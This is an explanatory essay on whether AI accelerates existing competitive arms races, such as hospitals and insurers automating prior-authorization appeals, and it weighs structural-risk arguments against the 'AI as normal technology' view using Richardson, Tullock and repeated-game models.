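# Does AI speed up existing arms races between businesses and governments, and is that dangerous in itself?

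## What does it mean to say that AI speeds up an arms race?

An arms race is a contest in which each side's effort to get ahead makes the others increase theirs, so that all of them spend more and their relative positions change little. The phrase comes from military history, where a standard example is the competition in battleships between Britain and Germany before the First World War, but it also fits many business rivalries. Businesses and governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) in many of these contests. Some writers think AI could do serious harm just by speeding up existing contests, even if no AI system ever becomes superintelligent, escapes human control or serves someone who means harm.

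American hospitals and health insurers are in such a contest. Insurers won't pay for many treatments unless doctors get approval first, a step called prior authorization, and they initially reject about one request in ten. Both sides have bought AI for this process. The hospitals' tools write the medical justification, fill in the forms and draft appeals, while the insurers' tools sort the requests and help decide them, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), an account of a workshop with executives and officials from across the industry. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites a 2024 survey in which 37% of large insurers already reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims.

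Both sides had good reason to buy AI tools. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public insurance for older people, only 12% of denials are appealed, but 82% of those appeals succeed. A hospital that can draft appeals at almost no cost therefore has good reason to send more, and an insurer that receives more needs a quicker way to answer them. Several people at the workshop described "bot wars", automated exchanges that multiply the messages behind a single request. By PHTI's figures, each round costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, or about $70 in total. Suppose AI halved that cost, but the two sides went through three rounds instead of one. The same decision would then cost $105. The halving and the three rounds are invented, but the direction matches the workshop's conclusion that AI may make the work cheaper for each organisation but has not lowered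 the cost of the system as a whole.

Hospitals and insurers are in a similar race over billing. Hospitals use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes, and fuller notes justify higher charges. Some insurers respond by "downcoding", paying for a simpler visit than the one on the bill. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports an estimate by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, an insurers' group with a stake in the dispute, that AI-assisted billing cost it about $942 million over two years with no matching rise in treatment. The American Hospital Association, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), rejects the accusation as unsubstantiated and points to older and sicker patients, who it says account for 19% of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024.

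Hospitals say they are losing, but the insurers' study suggests the opposite (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*). So nobody can show that the two sides have ended exactly where they began, only that neither is clearly ahead and that both are spending money to get ahead. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) describes an "automation arms race" in which both sides profit from escalation while total costs rise. If that is right, the two sides may not mind much, and the losers are the patients and employers who pay the premiums. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the contest that causes it an externality.

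### Why nobody stops

Game theory has a standard model of the problem, the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or escalate. With a hospital and an insurer as the players, and points for how well each does (the hospital's first), the payoffs look like this:

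| | Insurer holds back | Insurer escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Hospital escalates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the insurer holds back, the hospital gets 3 points for holding back and 5 for escalating. If the insurer escalates, the hospital gets 0 for holding back and 1 for escalating. The hospital does better by escalating in either case, and the insurer can reason the same way. So both escalate and get 1 point each, two fewer than if both had held back, and neither gains an advantage over the other.

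A multipolar trap is the same situation with any number of players. All of them would gain if everyone held back, but any player that holds back alone loses. Multipolar traps and arms races often overlap, but not always. Some traps involve no escalation, as when every scientific journal would like stricter standards but none wants to go first. And arming is sometimes a state's best choice, as the political scientist Charles Glaser argues, for instance when attack has the advantage over defence.

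Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) gave these traps their popular name, after the devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Alexander gave fourteen examples, including sweatshops, military budgets and cancer, and argued that the same process causes the worst of them. People compete for some prize. One of them finds a way to win more of it by giving up something else of value, such as safety or leisure, and the rest must do the same or drop out. Everyone ends up about where they started, but without the thing they gave up.

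Alexander's essay also describes four brakes that keep competition from making life unbearable: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination through laws, treaties and customs. This part of the essay matters most for AI because new technology tends to weaken the first three. Hospital appeals are a small example of a weakening physical limit. A clerk can write only so many in a day, but one provider told the PHTI workshop that "bots don't get tired of asking questions."

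Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blogger's long reply, objects that the argument for the trap assumes people are wholly selfish, and that it weakens a good deal if they are only 95% selfish. The objection has some merit. When two of Flood and Dresher's colleagues played a hundred rounds of the game, they often cooperated, and later theorists showed that even purely self-interested players can sustain cooperation if they expect to keep meeting. The payoff table also shows only the direction in which rivals will push each other, not how fast. Whether more rounds per year make things worse is a separate question, which formal models of speed address.

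### Harm without a culprit

Cases like the hospitals' have not fit easily into most discussions of AI risk. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described the usual division as one between misuse, where someone uses AI to do wrong, and accident, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Both categories concern the last step before the harm. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding structural risk, which comes from the incentives and surroundings that a technology creates. These can push even careful and decent people into harmful or risky choices.

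Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first example is Europe's railways, which helped to bring on the First World War, according to one prominent interpretation. On this view, armies moved by train on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Governments were acting largely from fear and uncertainty, and they had little time to find out what the others intended. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

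The other example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

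"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" distinguishes structural risks from other kinds by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. Changing the behavior of a lone terrorist or a careless programmer would remove most of the danger that person poses, but a structural risk would stay about the same. The paper compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

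The test needs some care because one stubborn engineer at Uber might well have prevented that particular crash. But the engineer could not have changed the pressure on every company in the business to show smooth rides, or the resulting chance that some car would drive with a safety feature off. The hospital case is clearer, since a hospital that gave up its appeal software would lose revenue and the contest would continue without it.

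The three categories also overlap. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident in the ordinary sense. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post by Whittlestone and a co-author, therefore treats structure as a perspective on any risk and warns against asking what share of AI risk is "structural". The category is still in use, though somewhat as a place for risks that the other categories leave out. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes, and defines them as harms from the interaction of many agents where no single one is at fault. It then concentrates on misuse and misalignment, partly because each structural risk tends to need its own remedy.

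### Two different races

"AI arms race" most often means the competition among companies and countries to build the most capable AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms that spend heavily on reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. In this kind of race, the fear is that developers will release a dangerous product too early.

The hospitals and insurers buy AI to fight over the same money as before, rather than competing to build it. Traders, advertisers, job applicants and armies do the same in their own contests. In these older races, the AI can work perfectly and still leave everyone worse off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe already draw this distinction by asking separately how AI changes the structure people compete in and how that structure changes decisions about AI.

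People often blur the race to build AI with the older races that AI speeds up. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines "competitive dynamics" to cover developing, deploying and applying AI. The two kinds of race feed each other, because customers competing in the older races help pay for new models, and each new model gives them another reason to upgrade. But evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other. For example, knowing that a laboratory skimps on testing does little to help us judge whether faster advertising hurts anyone.

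### Three claims, and what would count as evidence

The social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger calls AI an "accelerant" of existing dangers. This idea combines three claims: that AI speeds contests up, that the speed does harm, and that the harm could be catastrophic. The second and third claims each depend on the one before but do not follow from it.

The claim that AI speeds contests up is the easiest to check. If it is true, rivals that adopt AI should begin to make more moves in a given period, or reply to each other's moves sooner, than the existing trend would predict. The share of US office visits that doctors bill as complex has been rising for a decade, partly because patients are older and sicker, so a rise this year proves little until someone separates out the part due to the software. Widespread buying of AI with no change in the pace of the contest would count against the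 claim, and so would cases where AI ends the exchange sooner. In one pilot, the pharmacy company Optum Rx and the Cleveland Clinic used a tool meant to settle authorization while the patient is still in the room, and reported 88% fewer appeals. The figure is their own and the pilot is narrow, but it shows that AI can shrink a contest when both sides use it together.

Harm from speed is harder to establish, because it requires a comparison with the same contest at a slower pace. By one estimate, the US already wastes $266 billion a year on administrative complexity in healthcare, but that problem is much older than AI, and only what AI adds to it can count. It would be good evidence of harm if costs rose with the pace while what people want, in this case treatment, did not improve, or if regulators fell steadily further behind. It would be evidence against harm if faster competition brought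 customers lower prices or better service, or if regulators kept up. The evidence in healthcare is mixed. More than a dozen US states passed laws on AI in healthcare in 2025, but according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*, the technology is spreading faster than the rules.

General arguments will not settle this question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might bring down civilisation, notes that competition does not always reduce safety, since legal liability and the value of a reliable product can encourage it. The effects of competition, it argues, have to be shown in each setting. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI systems that act on their own, goes further and calls the structural risks of such systems mostly theoretical so far. The billing dispute may be a modest early exception.

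We can't wait for direct evidence before judging whether an AI-driven arms race could end in catastrophe, and the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against it because the technology is so new. Support for the claim would include a detailed account of how faster competition could lead to losses on the scale of a major war, or to irreversible damage, while every AI system does what its owner wants. Near misses would also support it, as would harms that compound from one round to the next without levelling off. The claim would be weaker if the damage tended to stop at some natural limit, such as the rivals' budgets, or if people reliably stepped in before it grew large.

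It would also lose force if the frightening scenarios required more than speed. One expert in the 272-person survey traced "quite severe harm scenarios" to competition, but the examples were mostly from the race to build AI, with developers cutting corners on safety or pressing ahead unwisely with AI that improves itself. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, described something closer to the older kind of race. Work thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and their "machine speed" put American forces at a disadvantage.

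## Why would AI speed up every contest at once?

Hospitals and insurers bought AI because each feared falling behind the other. Schmachtenberger thinks the same pressure acts on nearly every rivalry in the world, so AI will worsen many existing dangers at the same time. Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, a podcast conversation of more than three hours, set out the argument at length. Nate Hagens, the host, is an educator who works on energy and the economy. The two of them also discussed whales, chess and Taoism, but the argument about AI comes down to five steps:

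1. People and institutions pursue narrow goals and push the costs onto others.
2. When a technology gives its users an advantage, their rivals have to adopt it too.
3. AI improves almost every other technology, so it makes every actor better at pursuing every goal.
4. People who focus on a technology's opportunities move faster than people who study its risks.
5. AI therefore intensifies dangers that already exist, even before anyone builds an AI with general intelligence and goals of its own.

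The narrow goals can be unselfish. Schmachtenberger imagines an agency that fights world hunger and whose budget depends on how many people it feeds. Fertilisers and pesticides raise that number, but they also kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea. Officials who used less of them to protect pollinators would miss their targets and lose influence.

The plough is Schmachtenberger's example of a technology that becomes compulsory. Farmers who used one had to castrate an animal and beat it all day, which would have appalled a people who believed in the spirit of the buffalo. If such a people refused, their neighbours would plough, store surplus grain, survive the bad years and grow in number, and would win when the two groups came into conflict. Schmachtenberger admits that history didn't go exactly this way anywhere.

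Schmachtenberger thinks AI is unusual because it helps people make other tools. It can help with drones, drugs, bioweapons, propaganda, marketing and finance, and with the chips that run AI. A nuclear weapon, by comparison, doesn't make its owner any better at bioengineering. Military planners call technology with both civilian and military applications "dual use", and Schmachtenberger calls AI "omni use".

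Caution also costs money. A company that studies a product's risks thoroughly will reach the market late, or may conclude that it shouldn't sell it at all. A less careful rival gets the early customers and can spend the revenue on lobbying. Schmachtenberger adds that company directors have a duty to pursue profit and rarely pay for the damage themselves.

AI can speed up these contests without acting on its own. Schmachtenberger does fear an autonomous general AI, one that could set its own goals and that nobody could switch off, but he counts it as one more danger on a list that includes engineered pandemics and war. He calls the AI that armies, governments and companies use for their ordinary purposes an "accelerant" because it makes all of those dangers worse. For instance, AI might cut the cost of mining enough to make many unprofitable deposits worth digging up, which would lead to more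 mines even if the AI did exactly what the mining company wanted.

Schmachtenberger sees two ways for this to end badly. If many groups go on competing, they stay caught in multipolar traps until one of the dangers becomes a catastrophe. If one group gains enough control to stop the competition, perhaps with an AI system that runs the economy, nobody can check its power, and the result is tyranny. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, a sympathetic account of these ideas, calls these outcomes "attractors", a term from mathematics for states that a system tends to move towards. Schmachtenberger hopes for a "third attractor", in which people coordinate without a central ruler. He points to Taiwan's experiments with online democracy as a beginning, but he told Hagens that the odds didn't look good.

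### How well the steps hold up

The claim about narrow goals is the least controversial. Externalities are a standard topic in economics, and most environmental law exists because of them. But how much harm a company can push onto others depends on the rules it works under. Schmachtenberger himself mentions national forests, which a government can protect from loggers because it can enforce its laws.

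The mechanical tomato harvester is better evidence than the plough that useful technology becomes compulsory. Researchers at the University of California, Davis developed it in the 1950s, and Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* retells the political theorist Langdon Winner's account of what followed. The machine worked as its designers intended, but only well-funded growers could afford it, and the rest couldn't compete with them. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and Winner estimated that roughly 32,000 jobs were lost.

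Still, the pressure to compete lasts only as long as winning brings an advantage. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe two races that stopped. Chip makers competed for years on clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. They gave up in the 2000s because further gains cost too much and did little for overall performance. In aviation, airlines came to care more about fuel than speed, and the speed record that the SR-71, a military aircraft, set in 1976 still stands. So a race can end without a treaty or a ruler if winning it stops being worth the money. That is less likely when the prize is another firm's customers or another state's territory, since these keep their value however long the contest goes on.

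The claim that AI strengthens everyone for every purpose needs more care. AI may be useful in every contest without speeding them all up equally, because most contests include some steps that AI can't hurry. Suppose one round of a contest takes ten days, and nine of those go on paperwork that AI can do a hundred times faster. The round now takes a little over one day, so the contest runs about nine times as fast. If the paperwork had taken only two of the ten days, the same AI would leave a round of about eight days, and the contest would run only about 25% faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, then

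overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*). In the ten-day example with two days of paperwork, even an AI that did the paperwork instantly would give a speed-up of only 1.25.

Contests that consist mostly of words and calculations, such as insurance appeals, should therefore speed up far more than contests that depend on laboratories, factories or crops. Medicine involves both kinds of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI may speed up drug discovery, but the clinical trials that follow take years, partly for safety reasons. They also want researchers to ask whether trials could go faster. This could partly support Schmachtenberger's argument, because the faster AI makes everything else, the more a company gains by shortening the steps that are still slow,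 whether they are bureaucracy or safety checks.

The claim that bold competitors outpace careful ones has academic support. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites a long line of research in which competition, combined with externalities, leads people to take more risks. But the paper adds that nobody has adequately studied when this effect is strong and when it is weak. It suggests that the strength might depend on how much performance a competitor must give up for safety, and on whether that competitor is ahead or behind. Schmachtenberger goes beyond the evidence by treating the effect as nearly universal. His examples here are also mostly about companies that build new technology, so they are weaker evidence about the hospitals, advertisers and armies that buy it.

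Even if all four claims are roughly right, Schmachtenberger still has to show that the harmful uses of AI will outweigh the helpful ones before he can conclude that the dangers will grow on balance. If AI makes every actor more capable, it also helps the people who treat diseases, inspect factories and restore fisheries. Schmachtenberger agrees that AI could speed up work on cancer, fusion power and cultured meat.

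### Does the argument assume that civilisation is already failing?

Schmachtenberger expects the harm to win because of a theory he calls the metacrisis. In this theory, the main threats to humanity, including nuclear war, ecological collapse and dangerous technology, have the same economic and cultural causes, so a society that dealt with them one at a time would gain only a little time. He told Hagens that people would be using AI for other things if they weren't already in a metacrisis. The full argument depends on this belief.

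Many people would reject the view that modern industrial civilisation is unsustainable. According to *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, textbooks on AI governance tend to accept that some past societies were unsustainable but hold that modern industrial civilisation has, on balance, made life better. Schmachtenberger replies that people live longer without necessarily living better, and that the usual measures of progress leave out damage to nature and the rising risk of catastrophe. He also cites the Maya, Mesopotamia and Easter Island as societies that ruined their own land. These examples can't show how often societies collapse, because they leave out societies that ran short of something and adapted.

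It is hard to say what evidence would change his mind. If incomes, health and the climate all improved, he could answer that something unmeasured was getting worse. He nearly says this already: "The metric set that is definable is not the right metric set." The warning is sensible, since an institution that pursues ten targets can do great damage to something it isn't targeting. But if a theory discounts every favourable measurement, no measurement can refute it. Many years without catastrophe wouldn't refute it either, because the theory doesn't predict when a catastrophe would happen.

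Some parts of the conversation are more open to doubt. Hagens wondered why climate experts weren't discussing whether AI might bring carbon dioxide to 500 parts per million within a decade. The level was about 420 in 2023 and had been rising by two or three a year, so it would have to rise about three times as fast to reach 500 by 2033. The example of the mines will also prove wrong if AI makes mining and manufacturing more efficient and their total use of resources falls.

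A more modest version of the argument doesn't depend on the metacrisis. Butterick thinks AI could do lasting political damage without malicious users or malfunctions, by amplifying existing trends, above all the concentration of wealth. He expects this even if AI makes most people better off in the near term. One could similarly argue that where a contest already harms outsiders, speeding it up with AI will tend to increase the harm unless something limits it. Researchers can check this claim one contest at a time, without predicting the fate of civilisation. It is much weaker than Schmachtenberger's claim, since many contests could still be harmless or useful.

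### The case that AI is normal technology

The most influential opposing view comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They mainly argue against the idea of superintelligence, but their essay also challenges much of Schmachtenberger's picture. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explained that by "normal" they don't mean mundane or predictable.

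Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, because those effects depend on three activities that each have their own pace. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn the methods into products, and then people and organisations decide to use the products and change how they work. A laboratory breakthrough therefore doesn't immediately change a hospital's procedures. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most contests will speed up gradually, and governments will have time to see what is going wrong.

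Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats arms races between companies as an old problem with known remedies. American steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners could once compete by neglecting safety because passengers, customers and workers suffered most of the harm. Inspections, safety standards and lawsuits shifted the consequences to the companies, so cutting corners was no longer profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor would handle AI the same way, sector by sector. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which summarizes the essay, reports their view that safety works very differently from field to field, for example in aviation and self-driving cars.

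Self-driving cars are a good test of whether safety helps a company compete, because the companies took such different approaches. Uber sold its self-driving unit two years after its fatal crash in 2018. Cruise expanded aggressively and lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its owner, General Motors, then stopped funding the robotaxi business. Waymo, which was more cautious, became the leader. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped to decide who succeeded. It probably did, but these accidents were easy for the public to notice, and regulators could take a permit away. Fewer people would notice if an insurer's software wrongly refused to cover a thousand treatments.

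What strikes me as most important in this dispute is how far the two sides agree about the cause.

Schmachtenberger and the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor all blame companies' ability to push the harm they cause onto others, but they differ over whether governments can stop it in time. Governments can be slow to act, as when steamboat boilers exploded for decades before Congress set up an effective inspection system in 1852. Countries have no comparable legislature above them. Schmachtenberger emphasizes this because a state can enforce a logging ban at home but can't easily tell whether a foreign rival is secretly breaking an agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay, so they don't address the strongest part of his argument.

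### When competition does good

Economists would add that competition usually helps people who aren't competing. Sellers who can lose customers have to cut their prices or improve their products. Schmachtenberger accepts that markets would work this way if people chose rationally and bought only what improved their lives. He objects that companies have learned to create demand, as social networks do when they hold users' attention for advertisers, and that prices leave out environmental damage.

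Even so, many technological rivalries have turned out well. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, argues that nobody clearly won the "race" for computers. Charles Babbage, Alan Turing and Bill Gates all contributed, some people got rich, and today every developed country has computers. The post's main exceptions are particular military technologies in wartime, such as the atomic bomb. Computer makers may have spent fortunes only to keep up with one another, but the public got better computers. By contrast, a patient gains nothing when a hospital and an insurer exchange more letters about the same treatment.

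Competition can also reward safety. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, sees some merit in the view that the market will push AI companies to behave responsibly, but doesn't accept that governments can therefore stay out. The market rewards safety best when buyers can recognise a dangerous product and the seller pays for accidents. This protects airline passengers to some extent, but it does very little for people who live downstream from a mine, because the mine's customers are elsewhere and may never learn that it polluted the river.

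### How each side has fared

By late 2026 the dispute had narrowed. Kapoor and Narayanan reported in May that the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their "normal technology" account of the economy. Growth was about average, US unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. But Thompson rejected their view of the risks. AI can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and its developers don't always know what a new model can do. He thought this might justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some products.

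Kapoor and Narayanan replied that their argument about slow adoption had never covered misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. With misuse, the outcome depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They recommended resilience, meaning many separate defences across society, and warned that bans on dangerous models would erode as rivals caught up. Their view relies on ordinary regulation, but they admitted that governments had been reluctant to invest in resilience and blamed "sclerosis" in Washington.

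Other critics questioned the comparison with electricity. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) argued that AI is far harder to understand than earlier technologies. The blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that everything depends on whether AI can eventually learn all human skills, and sees no reason why it can't. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual impact doesn't make a technology normal. It also insists that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks, which is a very clear example of the arms-race reasoning Schmachtenberger describes.

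Narayanan and Kapoor have had less success predicting the pace of AI itself. In 2024 they suggested that the gains from building ever larger language models might be nearly over, as had happened with clock speeds. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues expected AI to keep improving quickly. They reported rapid progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but expert reviewers had rejected the papers that AI agents produced when given open-ended research. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) allowed that one development, AI that improves itself, could overturn the whole framework.

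Schmachtenberger's claim that AI would be useful for almost everything looks stronger than it did in 2023, when he described most systems as narrow. His larger claim, that AI makes the world's dangers worse on balance, has not been disproved, but there is little direct evidence for it. His opponents now agree with him somewhat more about institutions. Kapoor and colleagues now say that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change", but they want to reform the existing institutions, while he doubts that markets and competing states can survive in their present form.

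## When does speeding up a contest make it more harmful?

Schmachtenberger doesn't expect governments to have time to correct the harm that AI does, but his critics do. On both views, the speed of a contest matters less than how it compares with the speed of corrective processes, meaning anything that detects and limits the harm a contest does, such as a regulator, a court, a treaty, an audit or a software patch. Acceleration is "even" when the rivals' moves and the corrective processes speed up equally, and "uneven" when the moves speed up more.

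*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress in AI without speeding up the institutions that respond to it. Those institutions already need years to understand a new technology. Officials in a hurry might also respond badly, for instance with restrictions that nobody can enforce.

Three simple models help show how uneven acceleration has to be before it does harm, and whether acceleration is harmless when it is even. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, so only the direction of the results matters.

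### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and pacifist, described an arms race between two nations with a pair of equations. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, explains them. With slightly simpler letters, they are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two nations' levels of armament, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each nation reacts to the other's weapons, while a and b measure how much the expense and fatigue of keeping weapons hold each nation back. The terms g and h are grievances that make a nation arm even against an unarmed neighbour. Each is negative if its nation is content.

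Let a = b = 0.3, k = l = 0.2 and g = h = 1, and count time in years. When both nations have 10 units of weapons, each adds 2 units a year out of fear (0.2 × 10) and 1 out of grievance, and cuts 3 because of the burden (0.3 × 10). These changes cancel out, so the race settles at 10 units each. Two nations that start with no weapons get about 63% of the way to that level in ten years.

If AI doubles all six coefficients, the race still settles at 10 but gets there in half the time. This even acceleration does fairly little damage, but the weapons do arrive earlier. Over the first twenty years, each nation holds about a third more of them on average, and a mediator has half as long to stop the race.

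Doubling only the reactions, k and l, makes the race run away instead of settling. At 10 units each, the nations now add 4 units a year out of fear and 1 out of grievance but still shed only 3. Starting from nothing, each has 17 units after ten years, 64 after twenty and 191 after thirty. In general, the race settles if ab is greater than kl and runs away if ab is smaller. Here ab stayed at 0.09 while kl rose from 0.04 to 0.16. A real race would stop when someone ran out of money, but it might reach a very high level before then, and a war might come first.

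Uneven acceleration does harm well before the race starts to grow without limit. When the two nations are alike, they settle at g/(a − k), so raising k by a quarter, to 0.25, doubles the level from 10 to 20. At k = 0.29 the level is 100. A contest can therefore look stable even when a small further rise in k would make it grow without limit. Doubling restraint alone would lower the level from 10 to 2.5.

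Peaceful intentions don't always prevent a race. Suppose both nations are content and have no quarrel with each other, with g = h = −1. With the original reactions, they disarm completely. With the doubled reactions, they disarm only if each starts below 10 units, and they race if each starts at 12. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggression is "really only defensiveness".

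Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The equations predicted that, if the two alliances were alike, the yearly increase would rise in a straight line with the total. It did, and the slope of the line implied that reactions exceeded restraint by about 0.73 a year, which means a runaway race. Richardson called the fit "marvelously good", but five years of budgets give only four yearly increases, and it is fairly easy to fit a line to four points. *Lewis F Richardson*, a post from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), mentions some support from the military spending of India and Pakistan. The equations have done worse in other tests, so they are better for working out what an assumption implies than for forecasting.

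The effect of speed depends heavily on what the rivals react to. Richardson also considered nations that respond to the gap between their own weapons and the other side's, so that the reaction term becomes k(y − x). Such a race always settles, however fast the reactions are. With a = 0.3 and g = 1, two equal nations would stop at about 3.3 units whatever the value of k, because neither has a gap to close. Richardson thought this version inadequate for nations, since arms races do occur. It may better suit businesses that only want to match a competitor and can relax once they catch up, though not those that see every addition to the competitor's strength as a new threat.

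It is hard to measure whether AI helps the moves or the corrections more. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of AI in cybersecurity, offers one method. It divides the insecurity that one more unit of attacking AI causes by the insecurity that one more unit of defensive AI removes. If this ratio, R, is below 1, an extra unit helps defenders more than attackers. But R can change during the race. At the start, it reflects only how much AI directly strengthens each side. Later, the attackers' AI also makes the defenders' AI less effective, which adds a term to R that grows with the amount of defensive AI in use. A good result for defenders in an early test may therefore not last. The outcome also depends on costs and on how each side responds, so R alone isn't enough to predict it.

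### Tullock's contest

The nations in Richardson's model react almost mechanically, but the economist Gordon Tullock modelled rivals who weigh what they put into a contest against what they are likely to win. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the many versions of Tullock's model and applies them to lawsuits, lobbying, elections and wars.

In the simplest version, n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each unit of effort costs c. A rival's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total effort. Each rival wants to maximise its chance of winning times V, minus the cost of its effort. In equilibrium, where no rival can gain by changing its own effort alone, each makes an effort of

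(n − 1)V / (n²c).

In a simple example, two rivals compete for a prize of 100, and each unit of effort costs 1. Each puts in 25 units and has an even chance of winning, so its expected profit is 50 − 25 = 25. If each had put in only one unit, their chances would have been the same and each would have saved 24.

Now suppose AI halves the cost of a unit of effort to 0.5. Each rival makes 50 units of effort instead of 25, still spends 25 and still has an even chance of winning, so neither is better or worse off. But if each unit of effort also does 0.2 of damage to people outside the contest, say through noise, delay or pollution, the extra effort doubles the total damage to them from 10 to 20.

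Under the formula, halving the cost of each round of an insurance appeal would double the number of rounds and leave the total cost unchanged. The hospital and insurance executives described something close to this. Patients might also wait longer.

If both sides end up with the profit they began with, why would either of them buy AI? The answer is that the first to buy it gains a lot. When one rival's costs fall to 0.5 and the other's stay at 1, the cheaper rival makes 44 units of effort against 22 and wins two times out of three. Its expected profit rises from 25 to about 44, while the other's falls to 11. If the AI costs 5, the rivals face these profits, with the row player's first:

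| | Rival doesn't buy AI | Rival buys AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't buy AI | 25, 25 | 11, 39 |
| Buys AI | 39, 11 | 20, 20 |

Each rival does better by buying the tool, whatever the other does, so both buy it and each ends up with 20 instead of 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma created entirely by a tool that made both rivals more efficient.

AI may also let newcomers into a contest that used to require expensive staff. If the number of rivals rises from two to five, their total spending rises from 50 to 80, even if effort costs as much as before. AI could also change how much effort improves the odds. In a version of the contest that Corchón describes, an exponent, ε, controls this effect, and total spending is ε(n − 1)V/n. When ε is zero, effort makes no difference, so rivals have no reason to spend anything. AI could raise ε if better analysis turns a small advantage into a reliable win.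 It could lower ε if every appeal letter becomes equally polished, because readers may then stop paying attention to polish and rivals would have less reason to spend money on it.

Doubling the effort doesn't always harm outsiders. Corchón separates contests that produce nothing of value, such as a fight over a monopoly, from contests that produce something useful, such as research. A government that cared about public welfare would try to stop the fight over the monopoly but might subsidise the research. The damage may also depend on something other than effort. For instance, if the damage comes from using electricity, and AI halves the electricity each unit of effort uses, twice the effort does no more damage.

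Real contests may be more wasteful than the formula predicts. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites many laboratory experiments in which people often put in more effort than the equilibrium predicts. If they do the same when effort becomes cheaper, total spending will be higher than in these examples.

### Rivals who meet again

Neither model allows for rivals agreeing, openly or tacitly, to hold back. One round of the prisoner's dilemma gives them no reason to hold back, but many rounds might. In the hospital and insurer's version, each side gets 3 points per round if both hold back and 1 if both escalate. A side that escalates alone gets 5. Suppose each side holds back until the other escalates, then escalates in every round after that.

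Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a point in the next round. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Escalating brings 5 points now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A player who cheats gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round. Cheating is worthwhile only if the later rounds matter little to the player, perhaps because they are far in the future.

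Speeding up a contest can make it more peaceful by bringing the later rounds closer. A manager might value a point a year from now at 0.4 of a point today. If the rival can respond to cheating only once a year, δ is 0.4 and the cooperation fails. If the rival can respond after six months, δ is the square root of 0.4, or about 0.63, and the cooperation holds.

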